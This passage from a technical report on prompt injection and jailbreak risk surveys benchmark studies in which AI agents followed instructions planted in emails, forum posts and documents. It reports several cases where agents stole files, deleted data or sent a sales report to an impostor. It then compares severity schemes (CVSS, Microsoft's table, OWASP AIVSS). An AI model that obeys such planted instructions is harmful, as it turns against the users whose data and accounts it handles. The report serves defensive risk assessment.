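The clearest evidence that larger models can be easier to hijack comes from a simpler task, ranking documents by relevance. Search services sometimes use a language model for this, and the owner of a document can plant an instruction in it to rank it first. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an earlier study of such attacks and confirmed that larger models were generally more vulnerable. In one test, the model had to pick the most relevant of four documents. The attack succeeded 8% of the time on Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, 56% with 4 billion, 94% with 12 billion and 95% with 27 billion.

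Attacks on the smallest Gemma model had a low success rate, probably because it couldn't follow anyone's instructions, including the attacker's. That did not make it a safe choice. Even without an attack, it ranked documents worse than a conventional search algorithm because it often failed to produce a valid answer. The larger models were useful rankers, so the attacks had more ranking quality to damage and did more harm.

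The trend had several exceptions. Results for the Qwen3 family were irregular, and in one test attacks succeeded 99.9% of the time against the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, more often than against any larger Qwen3 model. Attacks on two sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model with a different architecture, succeeded only about 3% of the time on average. That average includes zeros from a test in which Flan-T5 could not produce valid rankings, but the success rates stayed below 8% in the other tests.

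Yin and colleagues call their attack conditions unrealistic. In their full ranking test, the attacker knew which documents were irrelevant and could plant text in all of them. A ranker that follows the planted instruction only has to name a document, so the completion rate is close to 100%. These results therefore measure how often models follow planted instructions more directly than most agent tests do.

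The two sets of findings may be compatible. Very weak models often can't carry out a planted instruction, so some added capability makes them easier to hijack. Once a model can follow instructions reliably, its resistance depends mostly on whether it has learned whose instructions to follow. The two studies that found larger models more vulnerable did not test the Claude or GPT-5 families. Their developers train these models against prompt injection, and the models had some of the lowest attack success rates in the competition. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it by varying capability and injection training separately across a wide range of models.

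### What developers report about new models

The first published results for a new model usually come from its developer's system card, a report on tests done before release. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use the competition's benchmark in their reports, and Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of its attacks. Replaying the same attacks makes successive models easier to compare. When the competition's organisers replayed their attacks, the success rate fell from 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

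But the organisers also gave developers the attacks made against their own models, so a later model may resist those attacks because it has trained on similar ones. Anthropic warns in a recent system card, quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". It has also reported that, as a side effect of training, early versions of one model had learned to recognise injections in tool results but were more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in.

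In Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, cited in the same paper, an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts broke the model in 40% of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to a single type of technique, it broke the model in 64%. The unrestricted attacker had missed weaknesses that the restricted one found, so even an adaptive test can understate how vulnerable a model is.

A rater reading a system card should check how many attempts the attacker made, whether the attacker could adapt, and whether the product's own defences were switched on. Without these details, an attack success rate is of little use for comparing models from different developers.

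### What persistence does

An attacker who can send one planted email can usually send more. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

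A low attack success rate offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Rashidi's 336 failed attempts do not rule out a 1% success rate, which would give an attacker better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

But real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula often overstates how much repetition helps. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every agent is hijacked 5% of the time, or that one agent in 20 is always hijacked and the other 19 never are. After 100 attempts on each agent, the attacker would have hijacked 99% of them in the first case but only 5% in the second. Claude Haiku 5.5 was much closer to the second case. From its first-attempt rate of 4.1%, the formula predicts success in practically every scenario after 529 attempts, but Damianakis and Psounis succeeded in only 6.2%. Repetition also helped less in CAISI's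 tests than it would have if the attempts were independent.

Repeating the same text helps an attacker especially little. Rashidi ran every attack three times, and the success rate in any one condition never varied by more than 6 percentage points between runs. An attacker has to vary the attack to benefit from repeated attempts.

The formula can also understate the danger because attackers learn what works. In the competition, successful attacks on several models began to accumulate faster, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and reused it.

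When a rater has only a single-attempt rate, the formula gives a cautious estimate for an attacker who sends varied attacks and goes unnoticed. Measuring the success rate directly at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, is better. The rater can then use the rate for the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make before someone intervened.

### What to assume about an untested model

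A rater should assume that a new model can be hijacked, since attackers succeeded against all 13 models in the competition, and should not expect a higher capability score to raise or lower the follow rate. If the new model comes from the same developer and has had at least as much training against injection, its follow rate will probably be somewhat lower, though the results for GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano are a reason not to count on this. Until someone has tested the new model, the rater can reasonably use the previous model's follow rate, with a wider range of estimates if the new model is from a different family.

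A wrong guess about the stronger model's follow rate could be expensive. In the office assistant example with losses capped at $50,000, the upgrade reduced the expected loss only because the stronger model's follow rate was so low. If the rate had stayed at the weaker model's 20%, the expected loss per attempt would have risen from $3,000 to $9,000. The upgrade reduces the expected loss only if the new follow rate is below about 6.7%.

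A small test can help show whether a stronger model is easier to hijack. If the operator makes 44 independent attempts in the assistant's real setup and the model follows none of them, the operator can be 95% confident that the model follows attacks of that kind less than 6.7% of the time. The attacks should vary, and some should be written for the new model, because the operator would learn almost nothing from 44 copies of an email that failed on the old one.

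## Testing whether a hijacked model finishes the attacker's task

Sending planted emails to the office assistant can show how often it starts to obey an attacker, but not whether the attacker would have gained anything. Suppose one assistant ignores a planted email, while another searches for the files the attacker wants, opens the wrong folder and gives up. Neither completes the attacker's task, so the attack success rate is zero for both, but the second may succeed if the operator installs a better model.

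The expected-loss formula therefore needs separate follow and completion rates. Testers also need to record whether the agent reached the planted text, because an agent that never got to the web page containing it hasn't resisted the attack.

### Agents that obeyed and then failed

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents turned to an attacker's task and how often they finished it, using working copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. They gave the agents simple tasks, such as upvoting a post or commenting on an issue. The attacker could only write posts and comments, as any member of the public can, and planted instructions in them, such as to delete the user's project or change the email address on the user's account. A language model judged whether the agent had turned to the attacker's task, and a program checked the site afterwards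 for the result the attacker wanted.

Depending on the model and set-up, agents started the attacker's task in 17% to 86% of 84 test cases and finished it in 0% to 17%. These are the main results, with the completion rate worked out from the other two columns:

| | Started the attacker's task | Finished it | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% |
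| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

Evtimov and colleagues called this "security through incompetence". They reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that its first step served the attacker in nearly half the cases. After that, it often became confused and clicked on irrelevant things, and sometimes it returned to the user's errand. On ordinary tasks on the same sites, which were harder than the errands, the agents succeeded only 2% to 21% of the time. o1 did best on these tasks and also finished the attacker's task most often. The other four completion rates are based on one to three successes each, so the differences among them mean little.

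The o1 results also show that a change that lowers the follow rate can raise the completion rate. When the testers put o1's operating instructions in a different part of its input, it started the attacker's task in 49 cases instead of 72, but it still finished 13, compared with 14 before. The change had apparently prevented mostly attacks that o1 would have failed to complete anyway. A rater who multiplied the new follow rate by the old completion rate would have predicted about 10 successes. Raters therefore need to measure the completion rate again after any change that lowers the follow rate.

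In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on agents that operate a whole computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agents looked up instructions, such as how to install some software, on a forum, a file-sharing site or a chat service where the attacker had planted harmful steps. In the main test, each of the 864 cases began on the page with the planted text, so that an agent that couldn't find the page would not be counted as resisting the attack.

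| | Attempted the attacker's task | Finished it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator agent | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The two Claude rows fit the pattern assumed in this report's invented examples. The newer model attempted the attacker's task less often than the older one but had a higher completion rate, about 67% compared with 42%. These rates are approximate because Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted a success if any run succeeded. A tester who looked only at attempts would have concluded that the upgrade made the agent safer.

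How often an agent finished also depended heavily on what the attacker wanted. On the file-sharing site, GPT-4o attempted 94% of the tasks that tampered with the user's system and succeeded in 91%. It attempted 73% of the tasks that stole the user's files and succeeded in none. No agent stole files through the file-sharing site or the forum, although some tried in more than half the cases. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task. Deleting a file can take a single command, while stealing one means finding it, copying its contents and getting them out through a website. Theft sometimes succeeded through the chat service, where sending something to a stranger is easier. Someone rating a data-theft flaw in 2025 could have called it harmless because of those zeros, even though the files were safe only because the agents weren't capable enough to steal them.

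### Newer models on the same tests

Liao and colleagues later gave newer models 50 of their highest-risk cases. This time the agents started from the beginning and had to find the page with the planted text themselves. The researchers inspected each run by hand, which shows where attacks failed.

| | Never reached the planted text | Ignored or recognised it | Started but failed | Finished | Completion rate |
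|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 25 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 24 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 38 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 100% |

The attack success rate rose from 50% for Sonnet 3.7 (50 runs) to 83% for Opus 4.5 (46 runs). Among runs that reached the planted text, the two models followed it at similar rates, 91% for Sonnet 3.7 and 89% for Opus 4.5. Most of the increase came from Opus 4.5 reaching the page more often, and the rest from completing the attacker's task more often once it had started.

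With Opus 4.6 the success rate fell back to 50%, this time because the model recognised the attack in half the cases. In the other half it did everything the attacker asked. Once the completion rate is near 100%, further gains in capability can't raise the success rate on those tasks, and only the follow rate still matters. This may not hold for harder tasks. Liao and colleagues chose these 50 because earlier agents had failed to resist them most often, so the set probably contains few of the thefts that no agent could complete.

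Attacks on OpenAI's Operator agent succeeded in 10% of the same cases, or 42% when its warnings and requests for permission were approved automatically. The 10% rate is based on the optimistic assumption that a person who sees a warning always stops the agent.

In October, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) adapted tasks from both benchmarks in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*. On 42 tasks from WASP, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and 7.1% against GPT-5.6 Luna. On 65 tasks from RedTeamCUA, the rates were 46.2% and 38.5%. The Qwen figures count a success in any of three runs, while Luna had one run per task. Both models can evidently finish harmful tasks, so incompetence is a poor explanation for the low WASP figures. A better one is that an agent can do its assigned WASP tasks without reading the planted text, whereas in the RedTeamCUA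 tasks that text sits among the instructions the agent needs.

*ceLLMate* (2025), which describes a sandbox for browser agents, points out another weakness of WASP as a test of current models: its attacks are fixed, and developers have since trained models to resist attacks of this kind. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, strengthened the attacks before using them to test a defence. The *ceLLMate* test used no model. Instead, scripts carried out each of the attacker's 12 goals on GitLab directly, as a perfectly obedient and competent agent would. This does not measure how any particular model behaves, but it is an easy way to check whether an agent's permissions would stop an attack if the model obeyed the attacker and made no mistakes.

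Seip and colleagues also tried ten hard tasks on two frontier models with their standard safeguards on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten of the user's tasks, so it was clearly able to do this kind of work. Two of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Both times, it received an email from an address resembling a colleague's and sent the impostor a sales report, which is very close to what an attacker might want from the office assistant. Ten tasks are too few to call Opus 5 safe. Even if they were independent, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 26%.

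### What an average hides

The 57% average in CAISI's hijacking tests covers five attacker tasks. Besides the harmless email and the theft for ransom, the tasks were running a malicious script, sending out a two-factor login code, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day. Success rates were well above the average for some tasks and well below it for others.

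The malicious script was the most dangerous task because it often succeeded and would let the attacker go on to many other kinds of attack. CAISI noted that tasks like this can carry a disproportionate share of the risk. An average success rate gives the script the same weight as the harmless email, as if attackers chose their goals at random, but an attacker who knew that the script usually worked would choose it.

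Two models can also have similar averages and opposite weaknesses. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, let attacking models make up to 15 attempts in each of 21 scenarios. Overall, attacks succeeded in 7.9% of contests with Claude Opus 4.6 and 16.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus looks about twice as safe. But in larger follow-up tests, the ranking depended on the task:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
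|---|---|---|
| Revealed a secret it was meant to protect | 30 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Accepted a change from someone falsely claiming authority | 0 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

A company that chose Opus for its better average but used it to handle passwords would have picked the weaker model for that job. Defences can also help in some scenarios and not in others. When Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the models to trust the original task over later additions, successful attacks across six scenarios fell from 110 to 70 out of 270, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 out of 45.

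Jain and colleagues tested agents that had no working tools, so an attack counted as successful if the model wrote the wrong thing. Their results show that models follow the attacker's instructions more often on some tasks than others, but they can't show whether a model would complete a theft that takes ten steps.

### Coding agents with a robot arm

In a November 2026 study, *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, OpenAI models controlled a robot arm by writing code. The 36 simulated tasks fell into three groups: innocent requests that the surroundings made dangerous, harmful requests from a malicious user, and prompt injections planted in emails, software updates and similar material. For each run, people recorded whether the agent reached an unsafe outcome, refused, or tried and failed.

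No model refused or stopped to ask for confirmation, so differences in success rate between settings reflect how well the agent carried out the task. The most useful comparison is between three settings of GPT-6 Astra that differ only in reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works through a problem before acting.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Dangerous surroundings | Malicious user | Prompt injection | All tasks |
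|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70.59% | 50.00% | 90.91% | 72.22% |
| Medium | 76.47% | 62.50% | 81.82% | 75.00% |
| High | 94.12% | 100.00% | 90.91% | 94.29% |

More reasoning made the model considerably better at reaching unsafe outcomes but no better at noticing them. The underlying model stayed the same, unlike in the comparisons between Claude generations, so this is fairly direct evidence that capability raises the completion rate.

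However, the whole increase came from the two groups without a hijacker. For prompt injection, the rates stayed between 81.82% and 90.91% across all models and settings tested, with no upward trend. Those percentages fit 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the best and worst results differ by one task.

The likely reason is that the injected tasks were easy. In one, an email gave a false limit for how far a joint of the robot arm could turn, and the attack counted as successful as soon as the agent saved the wrong number in a settings file. GPT-6 Astra could do that at low effort, so extra reasoning could improve little. Drawing a recognisable picture with the arm takes more skill, and extra effort did help there. The figures of 72.22% and 94.29% therefore shouldn't be treated as measures of hijacking when rating a hijacking flaw. They support the narrower claim that capability raises the completion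 rate when the harmful task is hard enough for the weaker agent to fail.

The researchers repeated five tasks once each on a real arm, and GPT-6 Astra completed all five. None of these was a prompt injection.

### How much capability survives a jailbreak

For a jailbreak, testing completion means measuring how well the model works once its safeguards are bypassed. Complicated jailbreaks can distract a model so much that its answers get worse, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. If this loss were large, a jailbroken frontier model might be no more useful to an attacker than a weaker model that anyone can download.

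Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance. They did the work for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models they tested. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five models and compared each model's scores on five science benchmarks with and without a jailbreak. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, an absolute loss of 25.5 percentage points and a relative loss of about 39% of the original score.

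Averaged over all the jailbreaks and benchmarks, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, had a relative loss of 33.1% and an absolute loss of 20.4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, the strongest configuration, had a relative loss of 7.7% and an absolute loss of 7.1 points. Two-thirds of the absolute loss for Opus came from one benchmark on DNA cloning, where its score fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. It lost about 3 points on average on the other four.

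Severity depends more on how well a model performs after a jailbreak than on how much performance it loses. With a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still scored higher on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Averages across jailbreaks can also understate the risk, because an attacker will choose a good one. The jailbreak that did best against Anthropic's deployed safeguards reduced Opus's performance by only about 2%.

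These numbers may not carry over directly to an agent. The benchmarks use harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology, as stand-ins for the dangerous requests the jailbreaks were meant for. All five models come from one developer. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past current safeguards, so the study mainly shows what would happen if something similar did. Performance also fell more on questions that need more reasoning than on questions that mostly need recall, which suggests that it might fall further on long tasks.

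In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent running on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, and tried nine jailbreaks. The jailbreaks lowered the agent's score by an average of 40% in relative terms, from a starting score of 58.6%. They warn that they had adapted the jailbreaks to the agent only crudely, and that a more sophisticated attacker might lose less. The loss for agents could be larger or smaller than this test found. They advise against assuming in a risk assessment that a jailbreak reduces a model's capability unless someone has tested that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

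### A test for the office assistant

The operator can measure how an upgrade changes the completion rate by running the same attacker tasks on the old and new models. Everything else should stay the same, including the mail and file tools, the permissions and the standing instructions. The test needs a copy of the mailbox with invented contents, and the testers should own the outside addresses.

The attacker tasks should range from something almost any model could do to something the old model probably can't:

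1. Send a harmless message to an outside address.
2. Send out one particular file, which the planted email names.
3. Find the most valuable documents among thousands of files and send them out. The planted email doesn't say what they are.
4. Use real details from the mailbox to persuade a colleague in finance to change a supplier's bank details.

For the third task, the testers should assign the documents a monetary value beforehand. They can then record the value of the stolen files, as well as whether anything left the mailbox, and estimate the loss per finished task. The fourth task is finished only if someone believes the message. To test this, companies that already send their staff simulated phishing emails could include the assistant's messages among them.

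Testers should record each run as one of five outcomes: the assistant never read the planted email, ignored it, started the task and failed, finished it, or ran into a control such as an approval step. People should check at least a sample of these records. Testers should write some of the planted emails for the new model, as in the test of the follow rate. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote attacks for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

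If the new model resists well, the testers will have few hijacked runs to study. With a follow rate of 5%, 100 planted emails produce about five hijacked runs, and four completions out of five would be consistent with a true completion rate from 38% to 96%. An easy alternative is to have the employee openly ask for equivalent work, such as finding the documents about the acquisition and sending them to the company's lawyer. A model that can do this for its user can probably do it for an attacker. This test will probably overestimate the completion rate somewhat, because a hijacked model may return to the user's request halfway through, as GPT-4o sometimes did in WASP.

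The results might look like these invented figures, with a follow rate of 20% for the old model and 5% for the new one on every task:

| Attacker's task | Old model: completion rate | Old model: attack success rate | New model: completion rate | New model: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless message | 90% | 18% | 100% | 5% |
| Send a named file | 60% | 12% | 100% | 5% |
| Find and send the most valuable documents | 0% | 0% | 90% | 4.5% |
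| Persuade finance to change bank details | 0% | 0% | 60% | 3% |
| Average | 37.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 4.4% |

The average attack success rate falls by about two-fifths with the new model, but only because the two easier tasks succeed less often. The two tasks that could cost the company most were impossible with the old model and now succeed a few times in every hundred attempts. An operator who saw only the average would miss this, so those two rows are the ones to look at first when deciding whether the rating should change.

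If the new model also fails at one of the tasks, the testers should keep that task for the next upgrade. If it finishes every task every time, they need harder tasks, because the current ones can no longer show the effect of additional capability.

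## Scoring a flaw in a deployed agent

An operator can use any of three published schemes to rate a prompt injection flaw in a deployed product, such as one that lets a planted email make an office assistant send private files to a stranger. The schemes are CVSS, Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems, and OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has a different purpose, which is to rate jailbreaks by what the attacker gains.

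The scores below assume that the assistant reads mail when the employee asks for a summary, sends messages without approval, always works through the employee's account, and keeps no memory between sessions.

### CVSS 4.0

To calculate a base score, the rater chooses values for eleven metrics. Five describe how the attack works. The other six describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, first for the vulnerable system and then for any other systems the attack affects. FIRST counts two systems as one only if one exists solely to serve the other. The company's file store also serves the employee's colleagues, so it counts as separate from the assistant.

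| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Anyone on the internet can send the email |
| Attack complexity | Low | An ordinary planted email sometimes works |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack works in the assistant's normal set-up |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account at the company |
| User interaction | Passive | The employee only asks for a routine summary |
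| Assistant: confidentiality | High | It can send out the mail it has just read |
| Assistant: integrity | Low | The attacker can distort its summaries but not its settings |
| Assistant: availability | None | It keeps working |
| Other systems: confidentiality | High | It can send out private files from the file store |
| Other systems: integrity | Low | It can send mail in the employee's name but can't alter files |
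| Other systems: availability | None | They keep working |

Raters publish these choices next to the score as a string of abbreviations, so that others can check them. In the assistant's string, for example, "AV:N" means that the attack vector is the network.

The score comes from expert judgment, not from a formula for harm. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 sets of similar severity, had experts compare the sets, and gave each set a score. A combination gets the score of the worst case in its set, minus a small amount for each way it is milder. The worst case in the assistant's set scores 8.6. The planted email is milder because nothing stops working and the attacker can change little. This lowers the score by about 0.2, giving a base score of 8.4, which is rated high.

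If the operator now installs a stronger model, the base score should stay the same. FIRST defines the base score by characteristics that hold across all customers, and if an attack needs a particular configuration, raters must assume the product is configured that way. A vendor whose customers can choose between models would therefore score the assistant with the model that allows the worst realistic outcome.

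Resistance to attack could still affect the score through attack complexity. FIRST reserves "high" for attacks that must get past a security measure and would always fail otherwise. The number of attempts doesn't count, so a model that follows 5% of ordinary planted emails gets the same value as one that follows 20%. If only attacks written specially for the model succeed, a rater could argue that its training against injection is a security measure and choose "high", which would lower the score to 7.1. A rater could also reach 7.1 through attack requirements, because FIRST's examples there include attacks that may need several launches before one succeeds.

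The model's skill could affect the score through the impact metrics. FIRST tells raters to count only a realistic final outcome that they are sure an attacker could achieve. It also rates a loss of confidentiality as low if the attacker can't control which information gets out, as when a weak model searches ten thousand files and sends out whatever it finds. The vendor must assume the worst case, but an operator can override each base metric to reflect its own environment. An operator with a weak model could lower the confidentiality metric for other systems, which would give a score of 7.1. The metric for the assistant's own data would stay high, since even a small model can send out text that is already in its input.

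FIRST intends such overrides mainly for controls the customer has in place. A model's incompetence isn't a control, and it disappears with the next upgrade, so an operator who takes the lower score has to remember to raise it then.

| Change to the office assistant's rating | CVSS score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Only specially written attacks get past the model | 7.1 |
| The model is too weak to pick out valuable files | 7.1 |
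| The model can also persuade finance to change a supplier's bank details | 8.4 |
| The assistant reads new mail without waiting for a request | 9.2 |

The fourth row shows that extra skill barely raises a CVSS score at the top of the scale. Fraud against the finance department could justify raising the integrity metric for other systems from low to high, but this adds less than 0.1 to the score, which rounds to the same number. Confidentiality has no value above "high", so losing one damaging contract gets the same rating as losing the whole acquisition file. The largest increase in the table comes from more autonomy, not from a better model.

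The two adjustments can also cancel out. Suppose the weaker model is easy to hijack but can't find valuable files, while the stronger one can be hijacked only by specially written attacks but finds the best documents. An operator who made both adjustments would score both models 7.1. In the worked example with invented figures, a similar upgrade tripled the expected loss per attempt.

### Microsoft's severity classification

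Microsoft rates severity with named levels instead of a number. In its table as of November 2024, prompt injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf in an attack "requiring no user interaction". If the attack needs some interaction, such as a click, the rating drops one level to "important". If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats the problem as a content issue and assesses it separately.

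For this group of flaws, Microsoft says, "The severity of the vulnerability depends on the resulting security impact." The planted email leads to the theft of the employee's data, but the attack can't start until the employee asks for a summary. That request counts as interaction, so the flaw is rated "important". If the assistant read new mail by itself, the flaw would be rated "critical".

Replacing the model changes the severity only if one of the two models can complete the theft and the other can't. If the old model obeyed planted emails but never managed to send any data out, the attacker could only influence its output, and the flaw was a content issue. Once a new model completes the theft, the same flaw is rated important. Further improvements in skill don't change the rating, because the row doesn't distinguish between worthless and valuable data. Microsoft does make that distinction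 elsewhere in the table. An attack that extracts other users' inputs from a model is rated important if the inputs are confidential, but low if they are general or public.

Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so a flaw might be rated lower if the model rarely follows planted instructions, though the table has no rule for this. Microsoft can change the classifications at any time, so a rater should check the current table before relying on these levels.

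### OWASP's AIVSS

Of the three, only AIVSS starts from the idea that an agent makes a flaw worse. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and it was still the current version in July, according to *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026).

OWASP's central idea, the "amplification principle", is that an agent's ability to plan, use tools and keep a memory increases the harm a flaw can do. In ordinary software, the application's permissions set a fixed limit on that harm. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP considers it catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

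The rater starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. These are reasonable values for the office assistant:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | It sends mail without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can read and send, but only mail and files |
| Natural language | 1.0 | Ordinary text directly steers its actions |
| Context | 0.5 | It bases decisions on a narrow set of material |
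| Non-determinism | 1.0 | The same email can lead to different actions |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show what it did but not why |
| Persistence | 0.5 | It has a memory only within a session |
| Identity | 0.0 | It always uses the same account |
| Multiple agents | 0.0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It can't change its own settings or code |
| **Sum** | **5.0** | |

Two formulas turn this sum into a score:

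agentic uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + agentic uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that it works, and 0.50 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation. A researcher has demonstrated the planted email, and the operator has done nothing about it yet:

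agentic uplift = (10 − 8.4) × 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.776

AIVSS score = (8.4 + 0.776) × 1.00 = 9.176, which rounds to 9.2

AIVSS has the same severity bands as CVSS, so the flaw moves from high to critical. If the operator added strong mitigations and tested them, the score would fall to 6.1, which is medium.

### Whether any AIVSS factor measures skill

Replacing the model leaves the AIVSS score at 9.2, because none of the ten factors measures how well the model carries out a task. Autonomy depends on whether a person approves the agent's actions, and tools and persistence depend on what the operator has connected. A better model might even lower the score to 9.1, if it behaved more consistently and the rater reduced non-determinism to 0.5.

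This fits poorly with the amplification principle. The agent in OWASP's SQL injection example has to understand what it finds in the database, and a weak model might fail to do so. OWASP also lists new models among the changes that should trigger a new assessment, but the assessment has no factor for recording that the new model is more skilled.

Version 0.5 came closer, because one of its ten factors was goal-driven planning, which OWASP defined as the capacity to create and execute multi-step plans. Version 0.8 replaced this factor with one for natural language. Version 0.5 also used a different formula, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then applied the threat multiplier. If the weaker model got 0.5 for planning and the stronger one 1.0, and the other factors kept the values above, the upgrade would have raised the office assistant's score from 6.3 to 6.5. This effect is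 small, and further upgrades would not have added to it, since 1.0 is the maximum and most current models that work as agents can plan in several steps.

Neither version 0.5 nor version 0.8 has a multiplier for model complexity. That multiplier appears in a different formula with the same name, in OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, the project's GitHub page as it stood in August 2025. In that formula, the rater multiplies nine ratings between 0 and 1 together, for matters such as data sensitivity and governance, and then multiplies the result by 1.0 for a simple model and up to 1.5 for a highly complex one.

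The multiplier would have been a poor measure of capability anyway. A small recent model can be more skilled than a large old one, and the multiplier raises a complex model's score even if the model resists attacks well. It would also have had little effect on that part of the score. If all nine ratings were 0.5, their product would be about 0.002, and the largest multiplier would raise it to 0.003.

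### A test on 56 attacks

The case for new schemes such as AIVSS rests partly on the claim that older ones can't distinguish between attacks on AI. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested this claim by rating 56 published attacks on language models with CVSS and three other general schemes. They chose eight attacks of each of seven types, including prompt injections, two kinds of jailbreak, and attacks that copy a model or poison its training data.

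Rating so many attacks by hand would have taken too long, so three language models rated them, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the results and reviewed the reasoning. The ratings on each factor varied little from attack to attack, especially in schemes like CVSS that offer a few fixed values for each factor. Schemes with more general factors distinguished somewhat better between attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the traditional factors don't suit attacks on language models.

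Averaging may explain part of this result, because combining three ratings and rounding to the nearest value pulls unusual ratings towards the middle. To check their method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models rate nine known software flaws, and the CVSS values fully matched the official ones for seven of them. But these were ordinary flaws whose published ratings the models may have seen in training, so the check doesn't show that the models rate attacks on AI well.

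The study also rated attack techniques, not flaws in particular products. Most of the variation in a CVSS score comes from what the vulnerable product can reach and how an attacker gets to it. A prompt injection technique in a research paper isn't tied to a particular mailbox or file store, so a rater has little basis for choosing the impact metrics. The same planted email would get very different CVSS scores in an assistant that can send out private files and in one that can only summarise public web pages. The study is therefore good evidence against using CVSS to rank attack techniques, but weaker evidence against using it to rate a flaw in a deployed agent.

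AIVSS does not necessarily separate flaws better than CVSS does. OWASP scored ten invented scenarios, one for each of its main categories of risk. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands. Their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven scenarios critical and three high.

Given the office assistant's factor sum, the AIVSS formula raises any CVSS score by 48.5% of its distance from 10, so the difference between two flaws' scores shrinks by about half. For an agent with a factor sum of 9.0, the figure is 87.3%, and two flaws with CVSS scores of 1.0 and 9.0 would get AIVSS scores of 8.9 and 9.9. An operator with many highly autonomous agents would find nearly every flaw scored near the top of the scale.

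This compression also reduces any effect that capability has on the AIVSS score through the CVSS score. If the operator of the weak model used the adjusted CVSS score of 7.1, the AIVSS score would be 8.5. The weak and strong models would then differ by 0.7 points in AIVSS, compared with 1.3 in CVSS.

### False precision and double counting

A score such as 9.2 depends on several judgments that another rater could reasonably make differently. A second rater might decide that the office assistant's guardrails keep its behaviour within narrow bounds, that its logs are complete, and that its memory within a session doesn't count. The factor sum would then fall from 5.0 to 3.5 and the flaw's score from 9.2 to 8.9, which would lower its rating from critical back to high.

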